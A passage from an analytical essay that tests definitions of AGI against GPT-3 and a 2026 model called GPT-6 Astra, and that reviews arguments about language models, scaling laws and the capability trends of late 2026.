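Both models scored zero for storing memories, so neither could go on learning from experience as a new employee does. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objected to the equal weights for this reason. A system that scores 90 per cent on speed gets nine points even if it retains nothing from one session to the next, and Reynolds doubted that anyone should call such a system generally intelligent. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits the framework for fixing its ten abilities in advance,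 so that a developer cannot pass by choosing favourable tests. The paper also points out that Hendrycks and colleagues never said whether answering prompts is enough or the system must also act on its own.

These differences greatly affect forecasts. Sarma and colleagues cite a survey of AI researchers whose median estimates were 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Rewording a single definition could move the answers by another ten to fifteen years.

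### The definitions applied to two models

The obvious modern counterpart to GPT-3 is GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026. Several prominent people soon declared it AGI. OpenAI trained the model on more than 100,000 graphics processors, in the company's largest training run so far.

| Definition | GPT-3 (2020) | GPT-6 Astra (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | No | Not demonstrated |
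| $100 billion in profits | No | Not at its release |
| Google DeepMind's levels | Perhaps "emerging AGI" | Plausibly "competent AGI" or higher |
| Chollet and ARC Prize | No | Passes the current test, but ARC Prize does not call it AGI |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | No | No published score, probably short of 100 |

GPT-3 could do hardly any job unaided, so it clearly fails the charter's definition. Astra is harder to judge. According to OpenAI, it scored 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, at roughly 40 minutes per task. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, fully passed 30.6 per cent of the 152 long professional tasks in Agents' Last Exam, as Berkeley RDI's *Agentic AI Weekly* (2026) reported in July. Astra replaced Sol within two months, so that figure is best read as a lower bound for Astra. Neither test comes close to covering most of the economy, and Tech Trenches noted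 that OpenAI's launch materials did not show how Astra met the charter's definition. If physical work counts, a model that works only on a computer would be unlikely to meet it.

The profit test gives an odd result because Astra had earned almost nothing on the day of its release. Anyone applying the test that day would have had to forecast the company's future sales.

Only the ladder definition might count GPT-3 as AGI. Morris and colleagues put ChatGPT on the first rung, and ChatGPT ran on a descendant of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. GPT-3 could often do the same tasks if the user supplied examples, so a generous judge might put it on the same rung. "Competent" seems a fair guess for Astra given its range, though nobody has compared it with skilled adults on most kinds of mental work. A critic and an enthusiast could accept both ratings and still disagree about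 whether AGI had arrived, because the ladder applies the term from the first rung up.

Under Chollet's view, the verdict has changed fastest. GPT-3 fails because it could not keep a new skill between prompts. Earlier in 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43 per cent on the new games, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. In September, ARC Prize published two scores for Astra, 62.7 and 99.9 per cent. By November, an updated version, GPT-6.2, had reached 100 per cent, and the best models from Google and Anthropic were above 97, according to ARC Prize's *Results*.

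Astra's two scores came from different harnesses, the software around a model that controls what it sees and remembers between moves. In ARC Prize's standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to write. The other harness also kept its hidden reasoning between moves and condensed long conversations. OpenAI had complained about the standard harness's limits in July. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first under the official rules. People keep their train of thought between moves, so the higher score is arguably the fairer comparison with them. ARC Prize also has a good reason to keep the standard harness, because it tests every company's model under the same conditions and the foundation believes a future AGI should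 manage without special help.

Astra also learned efficiently, at least when measured in moves. In the more generous harness, it needed fewer moves than the median successful human on 96 per cent of the levels. This surprised ARC Prize, which had expected people to remain more efficient than machines in this way. ARC Prize still declined to call Astra AGI, because the games have fixed rules and clear endings, which most real-world situations lack.

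Hendrycks and colleagues have published scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. GPT-3, which was earlier, weaker and limited to text, would almost certainly have scored below GPT-4's 27. Astra would surely beat GPT-5's 57, but it could not exceed 90 if it got no points for storing long-term memories. The economist Basil Halperin applied the definition informally in Roytburg (2026), *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, and concluded that "we just absolutely have not achieved AGI, even though the models are astounding". The weekend before, he had asked GPT-5.6 to move some old iTunes playlists to Spotify, and it succeeded only after three hours of supervision.

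Roytburg also mentions a ten-point list by Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, as a practical version of the same standard. One item is writing an Oscar-worthy screenplay, which very few well-educated adults could do, so anyone who uses the list is applying a higher standard without saying so.

### Declarations that AGI has arrived

In October 2023, the well-known AI researchers Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig published the first widely read claim that AGI had arrived, an essay in Noema magazine called *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*. They based the claim on breadth, since older AI systems did one job each, while the leading language models of 2023 could attempt almost any task someone could describe to them. They expected later generations to regard these models as the first real AGI despite their flaws, much as people now regard ENIAC, a clumsy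 machine of 1945, as the first general-purpose electronic computer. This is close to what Morris and colleagues meant by "emerging AGI", and anyone who accepts their ladder has little reason to object to the claim.

In February 2026 *Nature* published a comment by the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues, who also concluded that AI had reached general intelligence. They argued that general intelligence cannot require perfection or expertise in every field, because no human being has either. This is a problem for a definition that demands 100 points out of 100. A deaf adult would lose most of the points for auditory processing, but nobody would say that this person lacked general intelligence. The argument is weaker for memory. Someone who could never form a new memory would still be intelligent, but few employers would think that person could do the full range of intellectual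 work.

The declarations of September 2026 came with much less argument. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told reporters he personally believed the company had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). In a report quoted in Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and, when asked whether this was a formal declaration, a "mission concept or spiritual concept". The April deal probably made such remarks easier, because before it, OpenAI could have started a dispute with Microsoft over a great deal of money by announcing that it had reached AGI.

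Altman was more evasive. Earlier in 2026 he had called AGI "not a super useful term", and in July he said he believed that "we are now, like, in the singularity", as Gizmodo recalled. Siegler noticed that both Altman and Brockman described Astra's release as if looking back from a later date, when everyone would recognise it as the turning point. Their claim is hard to refute today because it depends on how people will see the release later.

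Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, wrote on X on 6 September that "AGI has arrived." He had also said in March that AGI was here, defining it then as the ability to create a billion-dollar company, but this time he gave no definition. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) lists his financial interests: Nvidia had put $30 billion into OpenAI in February, had supplied the chips that trained Astra, and expected to supply 400,000 more. Without a definition or a test, readers can rely only on Huang's authority, which these interests weaken, although they don't make his claim false.

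Some researchers concluded that the question can't currently be answered. Johnson told the Australian magazine Information Age that no definition or measure of AGI is stable enough to judge Astra by, and so did not think it had achieved AGI. Halperin suggested looking at interest rates instead. If investors expected AI to raise economic growth by several percentage points, interest rates after inflation should rise by about as much. These rates have risen three or four points since 2021, partly because of spending on data centres, but hardly moved when Astra came out. This is evidence about what investors expect from AI, but a machine could match a well-educated adult without doubling any country's growth rate.

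### Six traps

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues see this confusion as a reason to give up AGI as a goal. They describe six "traps", obstacles to choosing good research goals, and argue that talk of AGI makes each one worse. Their position paper cites many examples but does not compare research that aims at AGI with similar research that doesn't, so readers have to judge case by case whether AGI talk causes a problem or merely accompanies it. One rough check is whether the problem is also common where nobody mentions AGI.

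The trap they call the illusion of consensus passes that check best. People who share a word assume they share a goal, so they never argue about what it should be. OpenAI had one definition in its charter and another in its contract with Microsoft at the same time. The Next Web reported the charter's definition as systems "generally smarter than humans", but the charter's standard is outperforming humans at most economically valuable work. AGI talk causes this problem directly, because the problem is the word itself. But the illusion had weakened by 2026, and OpenAI's own president had called the concept fuzzy. Clearer terms would settle only part of the dispute. Sarma and colleagues found that people who use the same definition and look at the same data still disagree widely about when AGI will come and how dangerous it will be.

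The second trap is "supercharging bad science". If researchers have only a vague idea of what they are looking for, almost any result can pass as progress, and they can easily report an open-ended exploration afterwards as a successful test. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite a 2022 paper in which Fei and colleagues treated a model's ability to link particular objects with a wider visual scene as evidence of "imagination". That paper's title presents the model as a step towards AGI, so the inflated term and the AGI goal do appear together in this case.

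Yet most of the faults in this trap are widespread in machine learning. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite the complaint that a typical paper in the field presents a tool with a performance claim that nobody can refute. Astra's launch also fits poorly with the idea that AGI is to blame. A journalist at Fortune compared archived copies of OpenAI's announcement and found five altered figures, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. The reported rate at which Astra made things up changed from 4.2 per cent to 2 per cent and back again. Any product launch can include careless or self-serving figures. ARC Prize, whose purpose is to measure progress towards AGI, was the organisation that published both of Astra's puzzle scores and warned people against reading too much into them.

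Under "presuming value-neutrality", researchers treat a goal as purely technical when it contains a choice about what matters. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite the idea of "universal intelligence", which Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter published in 2007. Legg and Hutter scored an agent π by adding up its expected reward *V* in every computable environment μ:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) *V*(π, μ)

*K*(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment μ, so each extra bit halves that environment's weight. The formula gives most of the weight to the simplest environments, whether or not they matter to anyone, so it is less neutral than it looks. Caring for a sick child, for example, takes a very long program to describe and therefore gets almost no weight.

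Psychologists had the same argument about human intelligence tests long before anyone spoke of AGI, so the trouble comes mainly from the word "intelligence". AGI adds to it because scoring general ability with a single number requires someone to decide how much each part counts. Hendrycks and colleagues gave each part ten points, and because they stated these weights openly, Reynolds could object to them.

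A "goal lottery" occurs when a field adopts a goal because of luck or incentives rather than good reasons. One example is OpenAI's decision to define AGI by economic value, which suits a company with investors. Another is the habit of chasing top scores on popular tests, even when those scores are a poor guide to how a model performs in use. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues doubt that ARC helps, since in practice it gives companies another score to chase. In 2026, scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from under 1 per cent to 100 per cent within months. The models had become much better, the companies had worked on this particular test, or probably both.

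In this trap, AGI talk seems to be mostly a result of commercial incentives rather than their cause. Nvidia would want to sell chips even if nobody had coined the term AGI, and Huang uses the term because it helps sell them. Fashion also shaped the field long before AGI talk did, when researchers neglected neural networks for decades.

"Generality debt" is modelled on "technical debt", the programmers' term for shortcuts that create extra work later. Developers build a system that can supposedly do anything, and so put off deciding what it is for and how to test it. An engineer can check a bridge against the loads it must carry, but nobody can list the normal operating conditions of a system sold as able to act in any environment. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues count at least eight meanings of "generality" in machine learning, including the number of tasks, the kinds of data and performance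 on unfamiliar material. The criticism is sound, but it applies equally to a company that sells a chatbot for every purpose and never mentions AGI. AGI talk contributes to the problem by giving developers a reason to want that breadth and to regard a narrower, more testable product as a step backwards.

The last trap, "normalized exclusion", covers several ways of leaving people out. Communities that will live with the technology have no say in its goals, AI researchers make claims about subjects such as psychology without consulting specialists in them, and universities can't afford the computers. The paper's best-known example is image software that labelled Black people as gorillas. Journalists reported it in 2015, and companies had still not properly fixed it more than eight years later. AGI was a fringe interest in 2015, so AGI talk can't have caused that failure. The contract with Microsoft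 is a better example, since two companies privately agreed on what would count as AGI, a technology meant to benefit all of humanity. The shortage of computing power at universities is also more closely linked to AGI, because the leading laboratories pursue AGI through sheer scale. The section "Effects on research topics, money and computing power" covers whether this has narrowed what other researchers study.

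AGI talk clearly causes the illusion of consensus and contributes to generality debt and the concentration of computing power. For bad science, hidden values and the goal lottery, the evidence shows little more than that they occur alongside AGI talk. This weakens the paper's argument less than it might seem, because Blili-Hamelin and colleagues claim only that AGI talk makes these problems worse. But it does limit how much improvement we can expect if the talk stopped.

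### The three recommendations

Their first recommendation is to set highly specific goals. A goal such as "read chest X-rays as accurately as a radiologist in a rural clinic" lets outsiders judge whether it is worth pursuing and whether a system has met it. When a goal is vague, developers can mean one thing while the public assumes another, and the developers usually get their way because they control the details.

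The second is pluralism, meaning many worthwhile goals and several routes to each, with computing power spread more evenly to match. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues object to assuming from the start that AI research needs a shared goal, though they accept that something like the climate crisis may need one.

They also want more people to help choose the goals, including users, experts from other fields, people affected by the results, and the workers who label training data. These people may spot uses and dangers that engineers miss.

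The first of these is compatible with keeping AGI as a goal, as the ten-part scoring scheme shows. Pluralism does conflict with that goal, because a laboratory that uses most of its computing power on one training run cannot also divide it evenly among a hundred projects.

### The case for keeping the goal

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues take seriously the view that AGI is a good goal and only needs better definitions. They admit that Morris and colleagues avoided some of the traps by separating disagreements about goals from disagreements about predictions and risks, and they say they cannot rule out further improvements. The scoring scheme that Hendrycks and colleagues published a few months later strengthens this case. Their co-authors include Marcus, a persistent critic of language models, and Eric Schmidt, whose enthusiasm for AGI the AI Now Institute attacked. If those two can agree on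 a definition, the concept is less hopeless than its critics suggest. The scheme also gave unwelcome results, since GPT-5 got only 57 points and none at all for storing memories. Researchers could work on that weakness, so here a definition of AGI produced the kind of specific goal that Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend.

A shared aim can also bring people together. Altman told an audience of young founders in June 2025 that when OpenAI announced it would go for AGI, 99 per cent of the world thought its founders were crazy, but the idea resonated with the other 1 per cent, according to a transcript in The Singju Post. Altman is not a neutral source, and the percentages are a figure of speech. Still, a new organisation can use a small group of people who all want the same improbable thing. This supports AGI as a goal for a company much more than for a whole field, where a mistake that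 everyone shares is harder to correct.

The strongest argument for AGI as a research goal is what laboratories pursuing it have built. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, which had been open for decades. The conjecture says that in every network that stays connected after the loss of any single link, one can choose a set of loops that together use each link exactly twice. Axios reports that Astra helped to improve a result on the gaps between prime numbers. The same model can also lay out a circuit board and draft a tax return. A project to build a tool for network theory would not have produced a tax assistant as well, and a funder who had insisted on specific goals in 2018 might have got neither.

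However, success after aiming at AGI does not prove that the aim was necessary. OpenAI might have built much the same models with the goal of a useful general assistant. Google DeepMind also pursued AGI, but AlphaFold, its best-known scientific achievement, had the specific purpose of predicting the shapes of proteins. Two of AlphaFold's creators received a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for it. The AGI ambition may have attracted the money and the people, but the work was guided by the kind of goal that Blili-Hamelin and colleagues favour.

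They give three replies to the case for better definitions. The first is that people want AGI as a goal because it offers one grand vision for the field, and that such a vision conflicts with pluralism however carefully anyone defines AGI. A single grand vision does conflict with pluralism, but a researcher could treat AGI as one goal among several, and many do.

They also argue that no definition can undo what AGI has come to mean to the public. "Intelligence" and "generality" sound good for almost everything, so people with a stake in AGI can attach any hope or fear to it and use it to ask for power and money. Events in September 2026 support this argument. ARC Prize had a careful definition, ran a careful test and stated plainly that it was not claiming AGI. Huang's post had no definition or test, yet it had passed 10 million views by the next morning.

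Finally, they suggest that if the field must have one overarching goal, it should be to support and benefit human beings. They point out that established methods can check whether a product meets people's needs, and they would leave disputes about the common good to democratic processes. But this goal is even vaguer than AGI, and people disagree about it at least as much. OpenAI could adopt it immediately, since its mission already says that AGI should benefit all of humanity. The proposal would have no force without the specific goals of the first recommendation, and once a laboratory has those, the overarching goal matters much less. According to The Next Web, OpenAI's official posts about Astra never used the term AGI. They listed test scores, and the company had still put more than 100,000 processors into a single model.

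## Whether language models are a step toward general intelligence

Putting that many processors into one language model is a sensible way to pursue AGI only if language models are at least a step toward it. Premise 3 of the distortion argument is that nobody knows that they are. Some critics go further and argue that a system trained on text can never learn what the text means. Supporters of the scaling hypothesis think that scaling up language models will be enough. The systems of late 2026 fit neither view well, because their developers kept the language model but added a great deal to it.

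### The argument that text is not enough

A few weeks after GPT-3 appeared, the computational linguists Bender and Koller (2020) made the best-known argument in principle. They argued in *Climbing towards NLU* that a system that learns only from text cannot learn meaning. According to *To Dissect an Octopus*, an essay on the debate, the paper grew out of a 2018 quarrel on Twitter and won an award at the field's main conference.

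Bender and Koller use "form" for the observable part of language, such as marks on a page, bytes in a file, or movements of the mouth or hands. They define meaning as a relation between form and something outside language, written *M* ⊆ *E* × *I*. This is a set of pairs (*e*, *i*) in which *e* is an expression and *i* is something a speaker can use it to communicate. To understand an expression is to work out *i* from *e*. A listener does this partly by using a second relation, *C*, which connects expressions with their standing meanings in a language such as English. "Open the window!" has the same standing meaning on every occasion, but the listener has to know the room to work out which window the speaker has in mind.

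With these definitions, the argument runs as follows:

1. Meaning connects linguistic form with something outside language.
2. A language model, defined as a system trained only to predict strings of text, receives only form.
3. Form alone does not contain enough information to recover the connection.
4. Therefore a language model cannot learn meaning.
5. A system that has not learned meaning will sooner or later give itself away in what it writes.

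The first two steps are mostly definitions. The conclusion about AGI depends on the fifth, because AGI is about what a system can do, and a system could lack meaning in Bender and Koller's sense and still perform just as well.

They defend the third and fifth steps with a thought experiment. Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is very good at statistics and learns to predict B's replies. It then cuts the cable and answers A itself. It handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks for B's experience with it, the octopus replies "Cool idea, great job!", because B used to write such things, and A may well be satisfied. Then a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and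 begs for advice on making a weapon. The octopus can't help because it doesn't know what a bear or a stick is.

Bender and Koller asked GPT-2 the bear question, and one answer was to punch the bear with a stick and run to the store. They also had GPT-2 complete "Three plus five equals" five times, and it never gave eight. They wrote that this problem was beyond GPT-2 and, they would argue, "any pure LM". That prediction had failed before the conference met in July. In May, OpenAI reported that GPT-3, which learned only by predicting text, could add two-digit numbers without a mistake when the prompt included examples.

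The failure points to a gap in the fifth step. Bender and Koller argued that an octopus with no grasp of meaning would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies. But it could instead extract general rules from the messages, as GPT-3 seems to have done, imperfectly, with three-digit sums that hardly ever occurred in its training text. Arithmetic is a favourable case, since number words get much of their use from their relations to one another. Still, an octopus that had read a thousand survival guides could probably give decent advice to A about the bear, even if it couldn't pick out a coconut from a row of objects. The third step holds for picking out the coconut, but it doesn't follow that the advice would be bad.

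Bender and Koller reply that the amount of text makes no difference, because the octopus may listen indefinitely. Their example of computer code makes this hard to defend. They imagine a model that has seen all the Java programs on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, but has never seen one run. They expect it to fail if asked to execute one. Colleagues pointed out that the code on GitHub includes unit tests, which are short checks that specify what a program should return for a given input. Bender and Koller conceded that a learner might get the meaning of Java from these tests, but only if its developer had equipped it to interpret them. They counted the tests as partial "grounding", meaning a connection to something beyond form.

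Ordinary text contains a lot of similar material, such as worked sums, or error messages pasted below the code that caused them. The argument is much weaker whether this material counts as grounding or as form. If it is grounding, GPT-3 did not learn from form alone, and if it is form, then form carries a good deal of information about the world.

They also cite evidence from children, who don't learn language from passive exposure. Dutch children who chose to watch German television did not pick up German, and English-learning infants learned to distinguish Mandarin sounds from a person in the room but not from a screen. These findings are good evidence about children, but a machine that processes 300 billion tokens learns so differently that we can infer little about its limits from them.

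In *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, Bowman accepted the core of Bender and Koller's argument, at least for some common definitions of meaning, but denied that it predicts anything about text-only tasks. A translation program might build a detailed internal model of the world from text alone and use it to interpret every sentence. Under these definitions, no meaning would be involved, however good the translations were. Bender and Koller had anticipated this difficulty, writing that if programs trained on each language separately ever translated as well as programs trained on paired sentences, this would seem to contradict their conclusion. But they allowed that accurate translation might not require understanding, so even excellent translations could not refute them.

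Bowman also argued that the argument doesn't cover models trained on more than text. Bender and Koller agree, and they exempt systems that also learn from photographs, records of successful conversations or labelled examples. Other researchers overlooked the exemption and the definitions. Bowman cites a paper that proposed a new training technique on the grounds that meaning can't be learned from form, although the technique still used only form.

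Developers now train leading models on images and on the results of running code, so the 2020 argument no longer applies to them. Bender's later objections concern terminology. Hanna and Bender (2025), in *The Myth of AGI*, call AGI a vague term that helps technology executives avoid accountability. In a June 2026 encyclopedia entry quoted by Voices of VR, Bender wrote that no coherent set of technologies corresponds to the phrase "artificial intelligence". Both objections leave open the question of what the systems can learn.

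*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) makes a more sweeping argument, which would rule out AGI by any route. It holds that producing general intelligence would require modelling systems that mathematics cannot adequately model. The usual objection is that brains are physical and that computers can in principle simulate physical systems. A simpler objection is that a program can do intellectual work without reproducing the process by which people do it. Nobody built GPT-3 by modelling a brain. Ruling out AGI would require showing that some intellectual work can only be done by reproducing the human process.

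Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, raises a related complaint about the *Nature* comment that declared AGI had arrived. He writes that its case rests on functionalism, roughly the view that whether a system has a mind depends on what it does. Philosophers dispute functionalism, but defining AGI by a range of tasks doesn't require it, because a system that did all of them without thinking would still qualify.

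### Chalmers and Askell on GPT-3

In Zimmermann's symposium, Chalmers agrees with the point that troubled Bender and Koller, that training on text is "mindless" because it only analyses the statistics of language. But he argues that predicting text really well requires some of the abilities that make up general intelligence, so training that rewards good prediction should eventually produce them, even if nobody knows how to build them directly.

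His most telling example was a type of puzzle: if *abc* changes to *abd*, what does *iijjkk* change to? As a graduate student he had known Melanie Mitchell, who spent years writing Copycat, a program for solving such puzzles. When Mitchell tried them on GPT-3, it did a reasonable job, with answers such as *iijjll*. Copycat was still better, but nobody had designed GPT-3 to solve them.

The argument doesn't establish how much training would be enough. A network can improve its predictions in many small ways, by learning spelling, style and facts, and may learn to reason late or not at all. Chalmers expected language models to have limits in principle, for example in perception and action, and suggested that coupling them to other mechanisms might overcome those limits. He was therefore defending language models as a first step toward general intelligence, a weaker claim than the scaling hypothesis.

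Askell was more impressed by in-context learning, which let GPT-3 take on new tasks without the retraining that earlier systems needed for each one. But she wrote that GPT-3 was far from human level at most tasks and that some of its abilities improved much less with size than others. GPT-3 also picked up opinions from a prompt as readily as tasks, so it had no stable beliefs of its own to reason from. If a prompt introduced the writer as Sarah, who likes science, GPT-3 continued as Sarah and praised science, but if the writer was Bob, who thinks science is nonsense, it continued with Bob's view.

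### The scaling law and what it predicts

In January 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues published the measurements that made the scaling hypothesis respectable, in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They trained language models of many sizes and found that the average error per token, called the loss, fell along a smooth curve. When neither the amount of text nor the training time held a model back, its loss *L* depended on its number of parameters *N* as follows:

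*L*(*N*) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / *N*)^0.076

GPT-3 had about 117 times as many parameters as GPT-2, so its predicted loss is about 30 per cent lower (117^−0.076 ≈ 0.70), falling from 2.30 to 1.60. This means that the typical probability the model gives to the token that really came next roughly doubles, from about 1 in 10 to about 1 in 5. Because the exponent is small, halving the loss takes about 9,000 times as many parameters.

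Such an exact forecast was unusual in AI, and it gave companies a reason to expect something in return for a very large computing bill. But it forecast only loss, which is an average over every token in ordinary text. Most tokens need no reasoning, and the few that do hardly affect the average. The GPT-3 results show how loosely loss and ability are connected. The formula predicts an 18 per cent fall in loss between the second-largest version, with 13 billion parameters, and the largest. Nobody could have predicted from that figure that three-digit addition would go from mostly wrong to mostly right, while accuracy on the WiC test of word meanings would stay at the level of guessing.

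Low loss can conflict with ability, because the best predictor of web pages has to reproduce their mistakes. Perfect prediction would make a model an excellent imitator of the people who wrote its training data, with no obvious pressure to outperform them.

The law itself also needed correction. Kaplan and colleagues had advised spending most of any extra computing power on larger networks and relatively little on more text. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that the two should grow in equal proportion. They fitted a formula with a separate term for the number of training tokens, *D*:

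*L*(*N*, *D*) = 1.69 + 406 / *N*^0.34 + 411 / *D*^0.28

The constant 1.69 is the error that would remain however large the model, because nobody can fully predict what people will write. For GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, the second term is about 0.06 and the third about 0.25. An infinitely large network trained on the same text would therefore have reduced GPT-3's loss by only about 3 per cent. GPT-3 was limited mainly by how little text it was trained on. Hoffmann and colleagues confirmed this with Chinchilla, a model of 70 billion parameters. It used the same computing budget as a model four times its size, but trained on more than four times as much text and performed better.

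This helped scaling at first by offering a cheaper way to improve models, but it also made the supply of text a limit. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that internet data is growing too slowly to sustain even the current rate of progress beyond 2028.

### LeCun, Chollet and Marcus on other routes

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, said in early 2025 that just scaling up language models would not produce human-level AI (Fortune, 2025). He has since left Meta to found AMI Labs, which develops "world models". These systems learn, largely from video and other sensory data, to predict how a situation will change and what an action will do to it. They predict an abstract summary of the scene rather than every pixel or word. LeCun's objection to relying on scaling alone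 has held up, because nobody built the systems of 2026 that way. His view that text prediction is the wrong foundation has held up less well so far, at least in programming and mathematics, though robots and household work would be a fairer test of it.

Chollet thinks more training on text gives a system more skills but doesn't necessarily make it learn new ones faster. His company, Ndea, combines neural networks with program synthesis, in which a computer searches for a short program that fits a few examples. When an OpenAI reasoning model did well on his first set of puzzles in December 2024, he called it a real advance that the earlier GPT models had not shown, and credited the extra computation it did while answering. Since Astra succeeded at his foundation's newest games, his disagreement with the enthusiasts has narrowed to whether systems that learn so well in small, closed games can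 learn as well elsewhere.

Marcus wants hybrids of neural networks and symbolic methods, meaning explicit rules, logic and computer code. In 2025 he argued that models which call on a code interpreter had accidentally vindicated him. He has a point, because a program that multiplies two numbers is the kind of reliable symbolic component that GPT-3 lacked. But in these hybrids a language model writes the program, and Marcus had expected much less of language models. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) recounts that he answered Huang's declaration in September 2026 by pointing to ten tasks he had drawn up with Brundage. They had proposed that success at eight or more would be strong evidence of generality, a threshold that many of his earlier complaints lacked.

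### What the models of late 2026 can do

The most widely used measure of progress comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. Its staff time skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, then have models attempt them. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. In its first estimates, METR put GPT-3's horizon at about nine seconds. The best models reached about an hour in March 2025 and up to 27 hours in November 2026. That month, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues estimated in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that horizons were doubling every 3.6 months.

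That is a tenfold increase each year. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis from early 2026, found the same rate and predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once companies were using a large part of their computing power for reinforcement learning and could no longer expand it so quickly. METR's November figures show no slowdown yet.

The individual horizons are much less certain than the trend. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports an estimated horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 per cent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours because METR had few tasks long enough to test it. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data and found that differences between the people who did the tasks could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than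 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to its more skilled people, a possible bias that remains untested.

A 50 per cent success rate is also a low standard for work that matters. For Opus 4.6, raising the required rate to 80 per cent cut the horizon to about one hour. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that even this overstates what the models can do, because benchmark tasks are tidier than real work. OpenAI and Google have published data on how their own staff use AI. At 80 per cent success, Naam's estimate of the best models' horizon on METR-style tasks was 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's internal figure (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes).

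The contrast probably overstates the gap. Naam inferred the 26.7 hours from other benchmarks, and when he compared the companies' own models with matching estimates, the ratios fell to 33 and 41. Real work also includes requests that nobody could fulfil as stated, which lowers any worker's measured success rate. But a gap of more than thirtyfold is too large to dismiss, so a 27-hour horizon should not be taken to mean that a model can replace an employee for three days.

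Mathematics gives clearer evidence, because a proof is either correct or not. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had solved the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, which concerns whether the equations of fluid flow always have well-behaved solutions. Astra then put the proof into a form that a computer could check. In October OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. They also proved the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about which problems computers can solve even approximately. The Riemann hypothesis followed in November, also with AI's help.

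Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture for years, found that its proof introduced a completely new construction. This is strong evidence against the idea that systems built on language models can only rearrange what people have already written, but it is weaker evidence of generality. As AGI Society points out, a stronger internal model found the Navier–Stokes proof, so it would be wrong to combine that result with Astra's abilities as if one system had both. Mathematics is also unusually well suited to the training methods that companies now use. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that capabilities had accelerated on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where software can check the answers.

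### Whether scaling or the additions did it

Those training methods differ from GPT-3's in that the model no longer has to imitate what a person wrote. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many attempts at a problem, a program checks them, and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. The quality of human text therefore no longer limits what the model can learn. Developers also give models tools, such as a code interpreter or a web browser, and time to work through a problem before answering.

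The scaling hypothesis, that size, data and computing power suffice "by themselves", doesn't fit this history. The 2020 formula has no term that favors a correct proof over a plausible one. The software around a model can also matter a great deal, as Astra's two very different scores on Chollet's games showed. Methods have been improving quickly too. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that software improvements alone double training efficiency every 4.5 months, a gain of about sixfold a year.

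Supporters can answer that reinforcement learning is just another way to use computing power, and that many of the improvements help only at great scale. The transformer, the network design behind GPT-3, brings much larger gains in big training runs than in small ones. This reply is fair, but it replaces the 2020 forecast, which concerned a particular method, with the looser forecast that whatever researchers invent will work better with more computing power. That is probably true, but it would be equally true if LeCun's world models had become the leading approach.

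The weaker claim, that language models were a necessary part, goes beyond the evidence, because nobody has spent comparable sums on an alternative. They were clearly an important part, though. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only what a model sometimes gets right, and a network with random parameters would never produce a valid proof by chance. Training on text supplies a starting point from which some attempts succeed. Bender and Koller, despite their scepticism, allowed in 2020 that large language models might become "important components" of a system that really understands language.

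Premise 3 is therefore still true as worded, but it supports less than it did. Nobody knows whether language models lead all the way to general intelligence, and there are specific reasons for doubt, such as GPT-5's score of zero for storing long-term memories. But a critic can no longer use the premise to suggest that work on language models wasn't progress towards anything. Language models are now the core of systems that do original mathematics and long programming tasks, which are a substantial part of the intellectual work people do.

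### Whether AI will finish the job itself

Many people who expect AGI soon don't claim to know how to build it, but expect AI systems to work that out. Chan and colleagues, a group that includes Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, state this idea most carefully. They say that as AI takes over AI research, it could set off an "intelligence explosion" that compresses years of progress into months or less.

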